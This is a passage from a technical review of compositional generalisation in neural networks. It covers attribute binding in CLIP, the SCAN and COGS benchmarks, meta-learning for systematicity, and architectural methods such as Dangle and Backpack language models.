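Some of this is due to the architecture alone. In an untrained image network, probes identified the objects 71% of the time before the subtraction and 66% after it. In the untrained caption network, accuracy fell from 60% to 26%, so training evidently contributed much more for captions.

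Summing object representations works because the objects are independent. Whether a scene contains a red cube does not depend on whether it contains a blue sphere, and a sum keeps their contributions separate. Colour and shape within an object are not independent in this way, because a scene contains a red cube only if the same object is both red and a cube.

No sum of separate colour and shape vectors can express that to a linear readout, even with one set of vectors for the first object and another for the second. Consider four scenes:

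- red cube, then blue sphere
- blue sphere, then red cube
- blue cube, then red sphere
- red sphere, then blue cube.

The first two scenes contain a red cube and the last two don't. But each pair uses every colour and every shape once in each position, so under any additive formula the two pairs have the same total score for "red cube". The readout therefore can't score both scenes in the first pair higher than both scenes in the second. A sum of words in positions was enough in the experiments of McCoy and colleagues, but a further network decoded that sum. A dual encoder has only the dot product, so it must combine colour and shape before the dot product is taken.

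### Predicting objects left out of the fit

An encoder could combine colour and shape by a rule that covers all objects, or it could add an arbitrary component specific to each familiar combination. Uselis and colleagues tried to determine which CLIP does by training small networks to predict its embedding of a scene from a list of the scene's colours and shapes. Training used between 10% and 90% of the possible objects, and the test scenes contained only the others. The researchers then applied linear probes, trained on CLIP's real embeddings, to the predicted ones.

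| Encoder | Values recognised | Objects recognised |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP captions | 100% | 21% |
| CLIP images | 97% | 17% |
| DINOv2 images | 100% | 10% |

These are the best results over all network sizes and training shares. Two other methods, based on decision trees, did no better. Uselis and colleagues conclude that CLIP's way of combining attributes is too complex to generalise, and that this is probably why images and captions don't match. If each encoder produces its own separate vector for every combination, nothing aligns the two encoders' vectors for a combination that training didn't cover.

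That is plausible, but the test is hard. CLEVR has 24 objects and PUG:SPARE has 96, so even with 90% of them the imitating network had to learn the rule from about 22 or 86 objects. CLIP itself learned from hundreds of millions of captioned images. A moderately complicated rule could be regular and still be impossible to recover from 22 objects. The result shows that no *simple* rule produces the object part of CLIP's vectors. It doesn't measure how CLIP handles combinations missing from its training data, since nobody knows which of these objects were missing.

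### Dual encoders trained from scratch

Uselis and colleagues next asked whether any dual encoder can learn binding that extends to new objects. They trained pairs of transformers with about 20 million parameters each. In each pair, one transformer received a scene of up to two objects, written as a list of symbols, and the other received a single value or object to look for. As in CLIP, the score was the cosine similarity of the two output vectors. The test scenes contained only objects that had never appeared in training, and the researchers created the wrong answers by swapping values between a scene's objects.

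Concept recognition generalised early. Object recognition stayed near the level of a model that ignores binding, then rose sharply once training covered enough of the possible objects.

| Possible objects | Share needed in training | Number of objects |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | about 50% | about 200 |
| 2,500 | about 30% | about 750 |
| 125,000 | 30% to 40% | 37,500 to 50,000 |

In the largest case, accuracy was below chance at 30% and nearly perfect at 40%. As the number of possible objects grows, the share needed falls, but the number needed still rises. The pattern also held when the scene encoder worked from pixels, using images of coloured squares with coloured borders, visual noise and overlaps.

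So a single vector compared by cosine similarity can support binding, including for new objects. The coverage experiment is less clear about why CLIP fails, because its models had two advantages that CLIP's ordinary training lacks. They had good coverage, and they were trained on queries for individual objects, with swapped objects among the wrong answers (in Lo's calculation, π was high). The experiment alone doesn't show which advantage matters more.

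The successful models were also easy to imitate. Small networks, given only the values in a scene, predicted their embeddings well enough to identify objects left out of the fit. To find the rule behind this, Uselis and colleagues compared three formulas for scenes of two objects with a colour and a shape each:

- Additive: u(colour₁) + u(shape₁) + u(colour₂) + u(shape₂).
- Products within objects: the additive formula plus v₁(colour₁) ∘ v₁(shape₁) + v₂(colour₂) ∘ v₂(shape₂).
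- Global product: the additive formula plus v₁(colour₁) ∘ v₁(shape₁) ∘ v₂(colour₂) ∘ v₂(shape₂).

Here ∘ means multiplying entry by entry, u and v are fitted vectors for each value, and v₁ and v₂ are separate sets for the first and second object. All three formulas predicted the values in new scenes. The additive formula failed to predict objects, the formula with products within objects did much better, and the global product did best. Across about 500 models with different settings, the global product fitted better in those that recognised new objects more accurately. When fitted to CLIP and DINOv2, the global product recovered almost no objects.

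Entry-by-entry multiplication is a compressed version of Smolensky's tensor product. It keeps only the diagonal of the tensor product's matrix, with shape as the role and colour as the filler. Multiplying shape and colour within each object follows the scheme of the toy example, and the scene is still a sum of objects.

The success of the global product is more puzzling, because it multiplies the two objects with each other. It can bind only because it has separate vectors, v₁ and v₂, for the first and second object. If these were the same, swapping the colours would only change the order of the multiplication, not the result. The global product can also equal a product within one object, in any entry where the other object's numbers are all 1. Its better fit is therefore good evidence that the models multiply attributes, but poor evidence that they multiply whole objects together.

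### The dispute over an inherent trade-off

Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) made a well-known argument that no such model should exist. *Is CLIP ideal?* sets out to prove that an embedding space like CLIP's can't represent both the basic content of images and the binding of attributes to objects, and that it has similar problems with spatial relations and negation. The proof for binding has three steps.

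1. The vector of an image with a car and a ball should be close to the vectors for "car" and "ball" and far from all others. The best position for it is in the direction of their sum.
2. A red car should still be closer to other cars than to a ball, so redness may shift the car's vector only a little. The shift should point towards the text vector for "red". Take it to be p × *red*, where p is a number that is the same for cars and balls.
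3. Adding everything up, a red car with a black ball has the vector of the car, plus that of the ball, plus a little red and a little black. So does a black car with a red ball.

The first step agrees with what Uselis and colleagues measured in CLIP, though closeness alone doesn't require an exact sum. The argument fails at the second step. The requirement is only that a red object be closer to "red" than the same object in another colour. In the toy example, turning a blue cube red adds (2, 0, 2) and turning a blue sphere red adds (2, 0, −2). Both shifts point partly towards red, which is (1, 0, 0), but they differ in the third entry, which binds colour to shape. Kang and colleagues call their assumption strong and argue that the conclusion survives if random noise is added to the shift. But the subtraction experiments found a component in CLIP that depends systematically on the object,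 so it isn't random noise.

Lo reaches the same conclusion more formally. Some vectors satisfy all the requirements in Lo's version, and four dimensions are enough for scenes with two objects, so any impossibility result needs a further assumption. The trained models of Uselis and colleagues, which perform both kinds of recognition almost perfectly in one embedding space, support this conclusion too. Kang and colleagues had also concluded that re-projecting CLIP's embeddings couldn't help, but this is hard to reconcile with a single matrix having raised accuracy on CLEVR from 58% to 95%.

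Their practical proposal doesn't depend on the proof. They compare every word of the caption with every patch of the image, instead of comparing two vectors, and a small network scores the resulting grid. On a test that pairs colours with natural objects, accuracy rose from 63% to 96%, where guessing gives 50%. On a CLEVR test where guessing gives 25%, it rose from 20% to only 40%. Other recent methods also make more than one comparison per scene. *Revisiting Compositionality in Dual-Encoder Vision-Language Models* (2026) scores phrases such as "a red cube" separately. Prakash, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) match scenes object by object in *Geometry-Aware CLIP Retrieval via Local Cross-Modal Alignment and Steering*.

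A single vector does have limits of a different kind. Lo considers structures nested inside one another, where each level binds b parts to roles by multiplication, adds them and rescales the result. Every level dilutes a change made further down by a factor of b, so swapping two of the innermost parts changes the cosine similarity by

2 / bᴰ

after D levels. With two parts per level, the change is 0.5 at depth two and 0.25 at depth three. In a space of 512 dimensions, like that of the smaller CLIP models, Lo sets the threshold for reliable detection at about 0.44, so only two levels are readable. The law is exact when the parts don't interfere with each other, while the version for a finite number of dimensions rests on one estimate that Lo has not fully proved. It also applies only to vectors built in this way. But a caption about "the dog behind the man with the red hat" already has nested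 parts, and the multiplicative scheme that solves the problem for two coloured blocks may not carry over to it.

Current models separate captions that differ by a simple swap much less than geometry allows. A text encoder has to keep paraphrases close together, which limits how far apart it can place a caption and its swapped version. For 18 text encoders, including versions of CLIP and SigLIP, Lo calculated the largest distance compatible with each model's grouping of related captions and measured the actual distance. The actual distance was between 25% and 35% of the maximum in every model. NegCLIP, whose training included rearranged captions, had the highest percentage. It was also the only model to move swapped captions clearly further apart while keeping related captions about as close as before. One would expect this result if the main obstacle is what training rewards.

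## Testing models on combinations they have not seen

Claims about stable vectors and simple formulas concern what happens inside a network. To test whether the network behaves correctly on new combinations, researchers instead leave certain combinations of familiar parts out of the training data, then give the trained network those combinations.

### SCAN and COGS

In SCAN, which Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni introduced in 2018, a network must translate commands into actions, so that "walk twice" becomes WALK WALK. In one version, the training data contain "jump" only by itself, translated as JUMP, but the test uses commands such as "jump around right twice and walk thrice". The training data show how "around right" and "twice" apply to other verbs, so anyone can work out the answer by combining the parts. *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (Lake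 and Baroni, 2023) reports that an ordinary transformer got 99.27% of the commands in this test wrong.

*COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) introduced a test that is closer to English. The network translates sentences into logical formulas that record who did what. For example, "hedgehog" appears in only one training sentence, as a subject ("A hedgehog ate the cake"), and the test uses it as an object. The test covers 21 kinds of difference like this between training and test sentences, with 1,000 test sentences for each.

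| Gap | In training | In the test |
|---|---|---|
| Subject becomes object | A hedgehog ate the cake | The baby liked the hedgehog |
| Active becomes passive | The crocodile blessed William | A muffin was blessed |
| Modifier moves from object to subject | Noah ate the cake on the plate | The cake on the table burned |
| Deeper nesting | Ava saw the ball in the bottle on the table | Ava saw the ball in the bottle on the table on the floor |

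The first two gaps are lexical, because they combine a familiar word and a familiar structure for the first time. The last two are structural, because the structure is new. COGS has 18 lexical gaps and three structural ones.

Kim and Linzen's networks got 96% to 99% of ordinary test sentences right, but only 16% to 35% of the sentences that tested gaps in the training data. On the structural gaps, they scored close to zero. On sentences with deeper nesting, 90% of the errors came from ending the formula too early. Dieuwke Hupkes and colleagues found a similar weakness the same year with PCFG SET, a test built on an artificial language of instructions for editing strings.

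The lexical failures depended heavily on how the networks were trained. Kim and Linzen's best network averaged 35% over all 21 gaps, so it scored at most about 41% on the 18 lexical ones. The ordinary transformer that Lake and Baroni used for comparison scored 94% on those. One likely reason is that Kim and Linzen stopped training when performance on familiar sentences levelled off. Róbert Csordás and colleagues showed in 2021 that training beyond that point helps with new combinations.

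The structural gaps have been harder to close. *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules* reports that a system from April 2026 got every lexical category of COGS completely right and failed only one of the 21 categories overall, scoring 0% on moving a modifier from object to subject. The training sentences never put a noun with such a modifier to the left of the verb.

### What pretrained models may already have seen

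All this assumes that the researchers control everything the network has learned from. Most language models are pretrained on huge amounts of general text, which surely includes sentences with "hedgehog" as the grammatical object.

Pretraining can help for other reasons too. Orhan (2021), in *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers*, found that it improved results on SCAN and COGS even when the pretraining text was entirely non-English or consisted of computer code. But *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) shows how much familiar words matter. When the test's words were replaced with ones the models had not seen in pretraining, the pretrained models' scores dropped sharply, while models without pretraining did about as well as before.

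A high score on SCAN or COGS is therefore weak evidence that a current language model can handle new combinations. Xu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*, call the problem combination leakage and avoid it by not holding out any combinations. Their task turns a string of four letters into a 4-by-4 grid, with each letter controlling four cells. They give the model all 16 possible strings with their grids, and it has to write a program that produces each grid from its string. A program that treats the letters separately can be short, while one that ignores the pattern has to list every grid. Programs are scored from 0 to 100, with higher scores for short, correct ones.

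OpenAI's o3-mini, a model from early 2025, scored 96 when each letter controlled a row, 27 when it controlled a column and less than 1 when it controlled four random cells. In the random case, its programs were almost always correct, but they essentially listed the 16 grids. A conventional test of outputs could have missed this. However, the models are old, and a model might use a pattern in its answers without being able to write it as a program.

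*Compositional Generalization via Structural Identification in a Category-Theoretic Framework* (August 2026) still describes language models as unreliable on new combinations. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, November 2026) does too, though it notes that the same models can solve superhuman tasks.

### Practising with thousands of small languages

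Lake and Baroni's 2023 method, meta-learning for compositionality, trains a network to work out new languages from a few examples. The network is a standard transformer with about 1.4 million parameters.

1. A program invents a small language at random. Four of its words each stand for one colour, and three are functions that repeat or rearrange colours.
2. The program produces 14 study examples and 10 new queries in that language. No query has more than eight words, and no answer has more than eight colours.
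3. The transformer receives the study examples together with a query, and training adjusts its weights towards the right answer.
4. The process repeats with other languages, for 100,000 in total. The weights are then frozen for testing.

In the language given to both models and people, "dax" means red, "wif" green and "lug" blue. The word "blicket" puts the colour after it between two copies of the colour before it, so "wif blicket dax" is green, red, green. The word "kiki" swaps what comes before it with what comes after it, so "dax kiki lug" is blue, red. Someone who has learned both words can work out that "wif blicket dax kiki lug" is blue, green, red, green.

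An answer counted as correct only if the whole sequence was right. The 25 participants got 80.7% of the queries right, and the transformer got 82.4% when it sampled answers from its own probabilities. The model from the best of ten training runs made no mistakes when it always gave its most probable answer. The transformer also made some of the same kinds of error as people, such as translating each word into exactly one colour, partly because Lake and Baroni had replaced some of the correct answers in training with typical human mistakes.

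They adapted the method to SCAN and COGS by shuffling the meanings of words between episodes. The error rate fell from 99.27% to 0.22% for "jump" and from 6.08% to 0.87% for the lexical gaps in COGS. The error rate stayed at 100% for the structural gaps in COGS and for SCAN commands with longer outputs than those in training.

Lake and Baroni claimed to have met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge, because a standard network could be as systematic as people once it had practised combining things. They added that the method works when a new language resembles the practice languages, but does not by itself extend to kinds of generalisation the network has not practised.

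### Where the practice stops helping

Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026), in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, trained their own copy of the transformer and confirmed the high accuracy, as it answered 95.2% of new queries correctly. They also found that 178 of the 200 test languages used a combination of function types that had already occurred together in training, and only one contained a new type. About 69% of the training queries had two to four words.

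Accuracy fell as queries got longer, even within the range used in training, from 98.4% for two-word queries to 64.5% for eight-word ones. It declined similarly as outputs got longer. For nine-word queries, one word longer than the training maximum, accuracy was 16.3%, and for queries of ten or more words it was below 1%.

The length of a function's arguments also affected accuracy. In "dax kiki lug", each argument of "kiki" is one word, but either could be a longer phrase. On seven-word queries for a swapping rule like this, the transformer got 74% to 78% right when one argument was a single word, but only 36% to 51% right when both were longer, even though the rule was the same.

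The most informative result comes from queries that use two functions: f, which swaps its arguments, and g, which keeps them in order. The study examples showed how to combine the functions, and the transformer could reproduce all of these examples. The table gives its accuracy on queries that alternate between f and g.

| Query | Both parts right when asked separately | Whole query right |
|---|---|---|
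| f, then g, then f | 98.8% | 0% |
| g, then f, then g | 100% | 2.6% |

The transformer correctly answered every query of the same length in which all three functions were f, so length was not the problem. About 80% of its answers to the first kind of query would have been correct if g had also been f.

Lake and Baroni's stated limit covers some of these failures, including the collapse beyond eight words, but not those on the alternating queries, whose lengths and function types were all within the range of the training data. Willkomm and colleagues conclude that the network has learned to put new symbols into familiar patterns without learning the rules behind the patterns, and that the 1988 challenge remains open.

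These results can't show whether the network is less systematic than people, because no one has given people the alternating queries. People also got about a fifth of Lake and Baroni's original queries wrong, and would presumably find longer queries harder too. But a person who could reliably solve both parts of a problem, and could see examples of how to join them, would very likely get the whole problem right at least sometimes.

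### New sequences that compute old functions

A combination can look new without requiring a new answer. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to apply sequences of functions to six-letter strings. "Filter" keeps the vowels, "mode" returns the most common letter and "sort" puts the letters in alphabetical order.

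Applying filter, mode and sort in that order to the string "banana" gives "aaa", then "a", then "a". Applying mode, sort and filter gives "a" at every step. The two sequences give the same final result whenever the most common letter is a vowel. For "tattoo", the first gives "o" and the second gives nothing, because mode returns "t" and filter removes it. A network that has learned the first sequence as a single operation will therefore often produce the right result for the second without combining the individual operations. Pruthi and colleagues call this composition equivalence.

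To measure the effect of having equivalent sequences in the training and test data, researchers grouped together all sequences that gave the same output for at least 1% of strings. When no group appeared in both the training and test data, networks trained to output only the final answer got 4% of the test items right. When every test sequence had an equivalent in training, they got 70% right. These results depend heavily on how equivalence is defined. When two sequences had to agree on 95% of strings to count as equivalent, the networks got 84% right even on test sequences counted as unrelated to the training data.

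Pruthi and colleagues also used functions that replace each letter with another according to a random table, so practically every sequence of functions does something different. The networks that output only final answers scored 0% on new sequences, even those of just two functions. Networks trained to write out each intermediate string were nearly perfect on new sequences of the same length as those in training.

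Gaps in what Pruthi and colleagues call module coverage reduced the accuracy of both kinds of network. If a function rarely came first in the training sequences but often did in the test, accuracy fell, and it fell further as the mismatch grew. The networks had evidently learned something about a function's usual position as well as the function itself.

Pruthi and colleagues found a similar effect of equivalence on real code when they trained Llama 3-8B, a pretrained language model from Meta, to predict the output of programs. The model's accuracy improved substantially when the training set included other programs that computed the same functions as the test programs, and only slightly otherwise. Replacing the functions' names with random strings did not change this pattern. Pruthi and colleagues do not claim that equivalence is the only cause, because real programs differ in too many ways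 to control for.

The success of writing out intermediate steps suggests a practical way round the problem. Zhang and colleagues' software keeps a long document outside the language model. The model writes code to cut the document into pieces, passes each piece to a copy of itself and combines the results. Each copy receives a short, familiar kind of problem, even if the whole task is new. After training only on short tasks, this system could handle tasks 2 to 64 times longer, while the same model without the software improved less. The whole system behaves compositionally here, but ordinary program code does much of the combining, so the result is not evidence about how the network's vectors combine.

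### Scale and coverage

Larger networks and more data can lead to compositional generalisation without any such help, at least in artificial tasks. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, built families of tasks from a shared set of matrices, called modules. Each task is defined by a small network that maps inputs to outputs using a weighted sum of a few modules. An ordinary feedforward network, without attention, receives an input and a description of the task and has to predict the output.

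With 16 modules and three per task, the predictions accounted for 95% to 100% of the variation in the correct outputs on tasks left out of training. This held for six ways of describing the task, including one that gave only examples of its inputs and outputs. The number of tasks needed in training grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks. Redhardt and colleagues also proved that a network can approximate all the tasks in such a family with a number of neurons that grows in proportion to the number of modules. A network that memorised every task would need exponentially more. The proof shows that a solution with fewer neurons exists, but not that training will find it.

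These held-out tasks were new functions, and the networks had no intermediate steps to learn from. Pruthi and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that networks trained on final answers cannot generalise to new functions. The way the parts combine probably explains much of the difference. Redhardt and colleagues add up all the modules at once, while Pruthi and colleagues apply each function to the output of the one before it. A network can learn how much each term contributes to a sum from many different sums, but in a chain the second function operates on a string that appears in neither the input nor the answer.

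Scale did not help when the training tasks covered the modules and their combinations poorly. Every module had to appear in training, and the modules couldn't fall into separate groups that never occurred together. If modules 1 to 8 appear only with one another, and modules 9 to 16 appear only with one another, different families of tasks can fit the same training data but differ on tasks that combine modules from both groups. The missing link between Rydel's two grids caused the same kind of ambiguity. Generalisation also suffered when a few modules were rare, but not when a few were very common.

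On COGS, making the transformer five times larger did not improve Kim and Linzen's results, but providing 100 examples of each new word instead of one considerably improved the lexical results. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) attributes vision models' success more to the variety of combinations in the training data than to the amount of data.

Redhardt and colleagues then trained a linear probe to recover the modules from the networks' hidden vectors and tested it on the held-out tasks. The probe was more accurate on networks that generalised better. In one condition, the input listed the modules directly, so a probe on the input would have recovered them perfectly. The networks that failed to generalise lost this information in their deeper layers.

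They found a weaker version of this relationship in four image generators, with prompts such as "a panda with melon as eyes wearing a Hawaiian shirt". Across 27 kinds of prompt, the probe's accuracy accounted for 49% to 76% of the variation in how often another AI model judged the pictures correct. Some prompts may simply be harder for both the generator and the probe.

### Inside a transformer that fails the test

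A network that fails a test of compositional generalisation may still contain a part that could pass it. Kumon and Yanaka (2025), in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, trained small transformers from scratch to translate English into Japanese or into logical formulas. In the training sentences, phrases like "on the table" modified only direct objects. In the test sentences, they modified indirect objects ("gave the girl in the room a hat") and subjects ("the friend in the room broke a cup").

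Kumon and Yanaka then searched each trained network for a subnetwork that did better. They kept the values of the weights fixed and learned which weights to switch off.

| Task and position of the phrase | Whole network | Best subnetwork |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese, indirect object | 47.0% | 91.4% |
| Formulas, indirect object | 55.3% | 91.2% |
| Japanese, subject | 0.0% | 57.0% |
| Formulas, subject | 0.1% | 12.4% |

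These figures show that much of what the network needed for indirect objects was already in its weights, mixed with other computations that produced wrong answers. Subjects were much harder, as they were for the COGS system from 2026. The search used examples of the combinations that the network had not seen, and the final test used other examples of the same kind, so the figures don't show that the network could have found the subnetwork without help.

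Kumon and Yanaka tested what the subnetworks relied on by removing grammatical information from the vectors, layer by layer, so that no linear probe could recover it. For indirect objects, removing either phrase boundaries or the grammatical links between words usually brought accuracy close to zero. The exception was translation into Japanese, where the subnetwork still got some sentences right without the links. After further tests that removed only information about particular modifiers, they concluded that the subnetwork also used a method that did not depend on grammatical structure, which it had learned early in training. A model can therefore get new combinations right partly by means other than combining the parts.

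### Good internal signals and poor answers

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, ran behavioural and internal tests on the same 12 language models. The models came from four families, each with a basic version, a version tuned to follow instructions and a larger version. The largest had 14 billion parameters. There were three tests:

- AddOne asks whether adding or removing an adjective preserves the truth of a sentence. A runner who set a new record set a record, but an alleged thief may not be a thief.
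- PLANE asks which conclusions carry over to a broader category. A red car is a red vehicle, but a small elephant is not a small animal.
- CompComb asks whether a compound names a kind of the thing it contains. A trenchcoat is a coat, but a turncoat is not.

The table gives the scores for the basic, instruction-tuned and larger versions, in that order.

| Family | AddOne | PLANE | CompComb |
|---|---|---|---|
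| LLaMA2 | 78.0 / 18.0 / 78.5 | 36.7 / 33.7 / 35.4 | 66.7 / 72.6 / 45.9 |
| CodeLLaMA | 78.5 / 75.4 / 54.9 | 33.3 / 42.7 / 33.3 | 95.6 / 71.1 / 93.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 77.6 / 20.9 / 12.6 | 33.3 / 34.6 / 38.1 | 77.0 / 73.3 / 71.1 |
| Gemma2 | 78.5 / 29.6 / 59.8 | 33.3 / 33.3 / 36.8 | 77.0 / 73.3 / 45.2 |

On AddOne, instruction tuning lowered the score in all four families, and the larger version did worse in three. On CompComb, the larger version did worse in all four. Yet the internal signals were above chance throughout and changed little between versions. These signals came from linear probes trained to predict the right answer from the model's vectors for AddOne and PLANE, and from cosine similarities between the vectors of the words for CompComb.

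Dhar and colleagues conclude that the models reliably form compositional representations but do not consistently turn them into correct answers. Part of this inconsistency may arise because some models give the same answer to every question. PLANE and AddOne use the weighted F1 score, which averages a measure of accuracy over the two possible answers. A model that always gives the same answer in a balanced test scores 66.7 for that answer and 0 for the other, for an average of 33.3. Five of the 12 models have exactly this score on PLANE. On AddOne, three different models have exactly 78.49, which is what a model would get by always giving the more common answer if that answer were right about 85% of the time.

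The basic models' high scores on AddOne may therefore reflect little skill at combining adjectives with nouns. The drops after tuning may also reflect little loss of that skill, since a model can lose many points just by no longer giving one fixed answer.

The internal evidence also has limits. Dhar and colleagues acknowledge that their probes show only that information is present, not that the models use it, and they recommend experiments that change the vectors. They also note that they studied only adjectives with nouns. A probe might succeed on AddOne by learning that "alleged" usually goes with one answer and "new" with the other, which would not require combining the adjective with the noun.

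### Vectors for combinations a network has never met

McCoy and colleagues found shared vectors for roles and fillers in every kind of network they studied. This is hard to reconcile with the fact that networks often fail on tests like COGS, because a network that represents "hedgehog as subject" by combining a vector for "hedgehog" with one for "subject" ought to be able to represent "hedgehog as object" in the same way.

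Their suggestion is that networks may form compositional vectors only for the combinations they have met. To show how this could happen, they use word2vec, an older system that stores one vector per word in a table. A well-known finding about word2vec is that

*king* − *man* + *woman* ≈ *queen*

Later researchers questioned how well the equation holds, but McCoy and colleagues assume it does for the sake of argument. Training moved each of the four vectors into place separately, based on how people use the words, and nothing in the table's design makes the equation true. If the training text had never included "queen", its vector would have stayed where it started. The table would still have regular patterns among the words in the training text, but no useful vector for "queen".

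A transformer computes a vector for "hedgehog" as an object from the same weights it uses for every other object, so that vector won't be arbitrary in the way that the one for "queen" would be. McCoy and colleagues recognise that a transformer is not a table. Their experiments with withheld pairs don't test the suggestion either, because the networks had been trained on those pairs.

The results from Redhardt and colleagues fit the suggestion, since the networks that failed on new tasks also had less orderly vectors for those tasks. But the fault may instead lie in how a network uses the vectors. Kumon and Yanaka mention a 2022 study by Yuekun Yao and Alexander Koller, who found that the encoder's vectors contained the grammatical information needed for the new sentences but the decoder failed to use it.

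Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by applying McCoy and colleagues' method to a network trained on COGS. They would first fit the formula to sentences like those in training, then use it to calculate the vectors for "The baby liked the hedgehog". They would compare these vectors with the encoder's own and give them to the decoder.

| Encoder's vectors for the new sentence | Decoder's answer from the formula's vectors | Likely source of the failure |
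|---|---|---|
| Far from the formula's | Right | The encoder, as McCoy and colleagues suggest |
| Close to the formula's | Wrong | The decoder, as Yao and Koller found |
| Far from the formula's | Wrong | Possibly both, or a formula that does not extend to the new case |

Kim and Linzen's networks would suit this experiment well, because copies that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training examples scored very differently on the same unseen combinations. If McCoy and colleagues are right, the copies that handle the hedgehog correctly should be the ones whose vectors for it as an object are closest to those given by the formula.

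However, their suggestion can't explain the wrong answers about adjectives, because the language models that Dhar and colleagues tested had almost certainly seen the phrases "red car" and "small elephant" many times in training.

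## Methods for recovering separable parts

Kumon and Yanaka showed with subnetworks that a network can fail on new combinations even when it contains most of what it needs to get them right. Researchers have tried to fix this by changing the network's design, its training, or the software that uses its vectors. They have tested most of these methods on benchmarks like COGS, which have no idioms and in which words rarely change their meaning. A higher score on these benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that a method helps with ordinary text, and a method that limits the influence of context could make ordinary text harder to handle.

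### Small changes to a standard transformer

Ontañón, Ainslie and colleagues (2021), in *Making Transformers Solve Compositional Tasks*, trained small transformers from scratch on 12 tasks, including SCAN, COGS, PCFG SET and simple algorithms such as adding long numbers. They tried three main changes to the design:

- Relative positions: the original transformer numbers the positions in a text, so the network has to learn about the seventh word and the eighth word separately. The alternative labels each pair of tokens by the distance between them, and the network can treat "two words to the left" the same way everywhere.
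- Copying: the decoder can take a token directly from the input, which helps with names and other items that reappear unchanged in the answer.
- Shared weights: all layers of the encoder use the same matrices, and so do all layers of the decoder. An operation learned once is then available at every layer.

With these changes and a somewhat larger network, average accuracy rose from 14% to 53%, but each change helped with different tasks. Relative positions raised accuracy on adding numbers longer than those in training from below 1% to 99%. Copying raised accuracy on COGS from 18% to 52%. Sharing weights raised the largest network's accuracy on new combinations in PCFG SET from 75% to 83%, but lowered accuracy on COGS for four of the six network sizes. No design got more than 2% right on SCAN's "jump" test.

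Ontañón and colleagues got their largest improvement on COGS by changing the task from writing out a logical formula to tagging words. The network gave each input word five tags, such as the word it depends on and its role there, and an ordinary program assembled the formula from them. Overall accuracy reached 78%. On the three structural gaps, where their other networks had scored about zero, the best tagging network scored 30%, 68% and 23%. But it got almost nothing right when a verb it had seen only on its own in training appeared after "to". One of the networks that wrote out the formula had scored 77% on those sentences.

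Someone has to invent these tags for each task, and they suit sentences in which every word contributes its own meaning. For "kicked the bucket", the program would need a special tag to make it ignore "bucket". The April 2026 system mentioned earlier has since beaten the 78% score, failing only one of the 21 COGS categories.

### Giving the decoder different vectors

Many researchers attributed failures on new combinations to the encoder. They argued that its final vectors mix information about words and grammar so thoroughly that the decoder can't recognise a familiar word in a new context. Two groups tested remedies on CoGnition, an English-to-Chinese translation benchmark. Its test sentences contain new phrases such as "the waiter he liked", each in five contexts. An ordinary transformer translated "The waiter he liked picked up his mail" as "The waiter liked to pick up his mail". It left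 out "he liked" in another sentence with the same phrase, and the waiter in a third.

*Learning to Compose Representations of Different Encoder Layers towards Improving Compositional Generalization* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2023) builds on evidence suggesting that an encoder's lower layers contain more grammatical information and its upper layers more information about meaning. Normally, every decoder layer attends to the encoder's last layer. In this model, each decoder layer instead receives its own weighted sum of the outputs of all the encoder's attention and feedforward steps, with separate weights for keys and values. With six encoder layers and six decoder layers, this adds as few as 12 × 12 = 144 parameters.

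*Disentangled Sequence to Sequence Learning for Compositional Generalization* (Zheng and Lapata, 2021) addressed a different limitation, which is that an encoder normally processes the source sentence only once, so its vectors must serve for every word of the translation. Their model, Dangle, encodes the source again before each output word, together with the words it has already written, so the vectors can specialise for the next word. Unlike the ordinary transformer, Dangle translated the new phrase "behind the small doctor on the floor" correctly in all five contexts.

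The table gives the results Lin and colleagues collected. CFQ is a benchmark in which the network turns questions, mostly about films and people, into database queries. The CFQ baseline used a pretrained encoder.

| Method | CoGnition: phrase wrong | CoGnition: wrong in at least one of five contexts | CFQ: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 28.4% | 62.9% | 43.4% |
| Mixed encoder layers | 20.4% | 52.0% | 59.4% |
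| Dangle | 24.4% | 55.5% | 66.1% |
| Dangle's successor | 16.0% | 42.1% | not given |

Unlike many methods from those years, both methods helped on both benchmarks, but mixing layers worked better for translation and Dangle worked better for database queries. Neither gain is evidence that the network had separated grammar from meaning. The mixing weights are the same for every sentence, and even giving all decoder layers one shared mixture reduced the error rate from 28.4% to 22.6%. The lower layers' vectors contain less context, so the decoder may simply have benefited from access to something closer to static word vectors.

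Dangle instead makes its source vectors more contextual, because they depend on the translation so far as well as on the source. Its success is evidence that a network can generalise better without making its vectors less contextual. Since it removes no context, it has no obvious disadvantage with idioms or ambiguous words.

Dangle requires more computation than an ordinary transformer. *Real-World Compositional Generalization with Disentangled Sequence-to-Sequence Learning* (2022) describes how the model re-encodes the source and recomputes all the decoder's vectors at every step. A 20-word translation requires 20 encodings of the source and 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 decoder vectors per layer, while an ordinary transformer needs one encoding and 20 vectors. The successor in the table saves some of this computation by re-encoding only the keys, and only at intervals, but it has twice as many parameters.

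General-purpose models have since overtaken both methods on CFQ. In 2026, Llama 3.1-8B, a 2024 language model with no special architecture, reached 81% on the same tests after ordinary fine-tuning. However, it had learned from vastly more text, some of which may have resembled the test.

### A sum of fixed sense vectors

Backpack language models restrict context much more directly. In *Backpack Language Models* (2023), Hewitt and colleagues give each word k sense vectors that are the same in every text. The output vector at position i is a weighted sum of the sense vectors of all the words so far:

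oᵢ = Σⱼ Σₗ αₗᵢⱼ C(xⱼ)ₗ

Here C(xⱼ)ₗ is the l-th sense vector of the word xⱼ. The weights α are never negative, and a separate network calculates them from the text. The model then scores possible next words from oᵢ in the usual way, with dot products and a softmax. Context can therefore change only the weight on each sense vector, not the vector itself.

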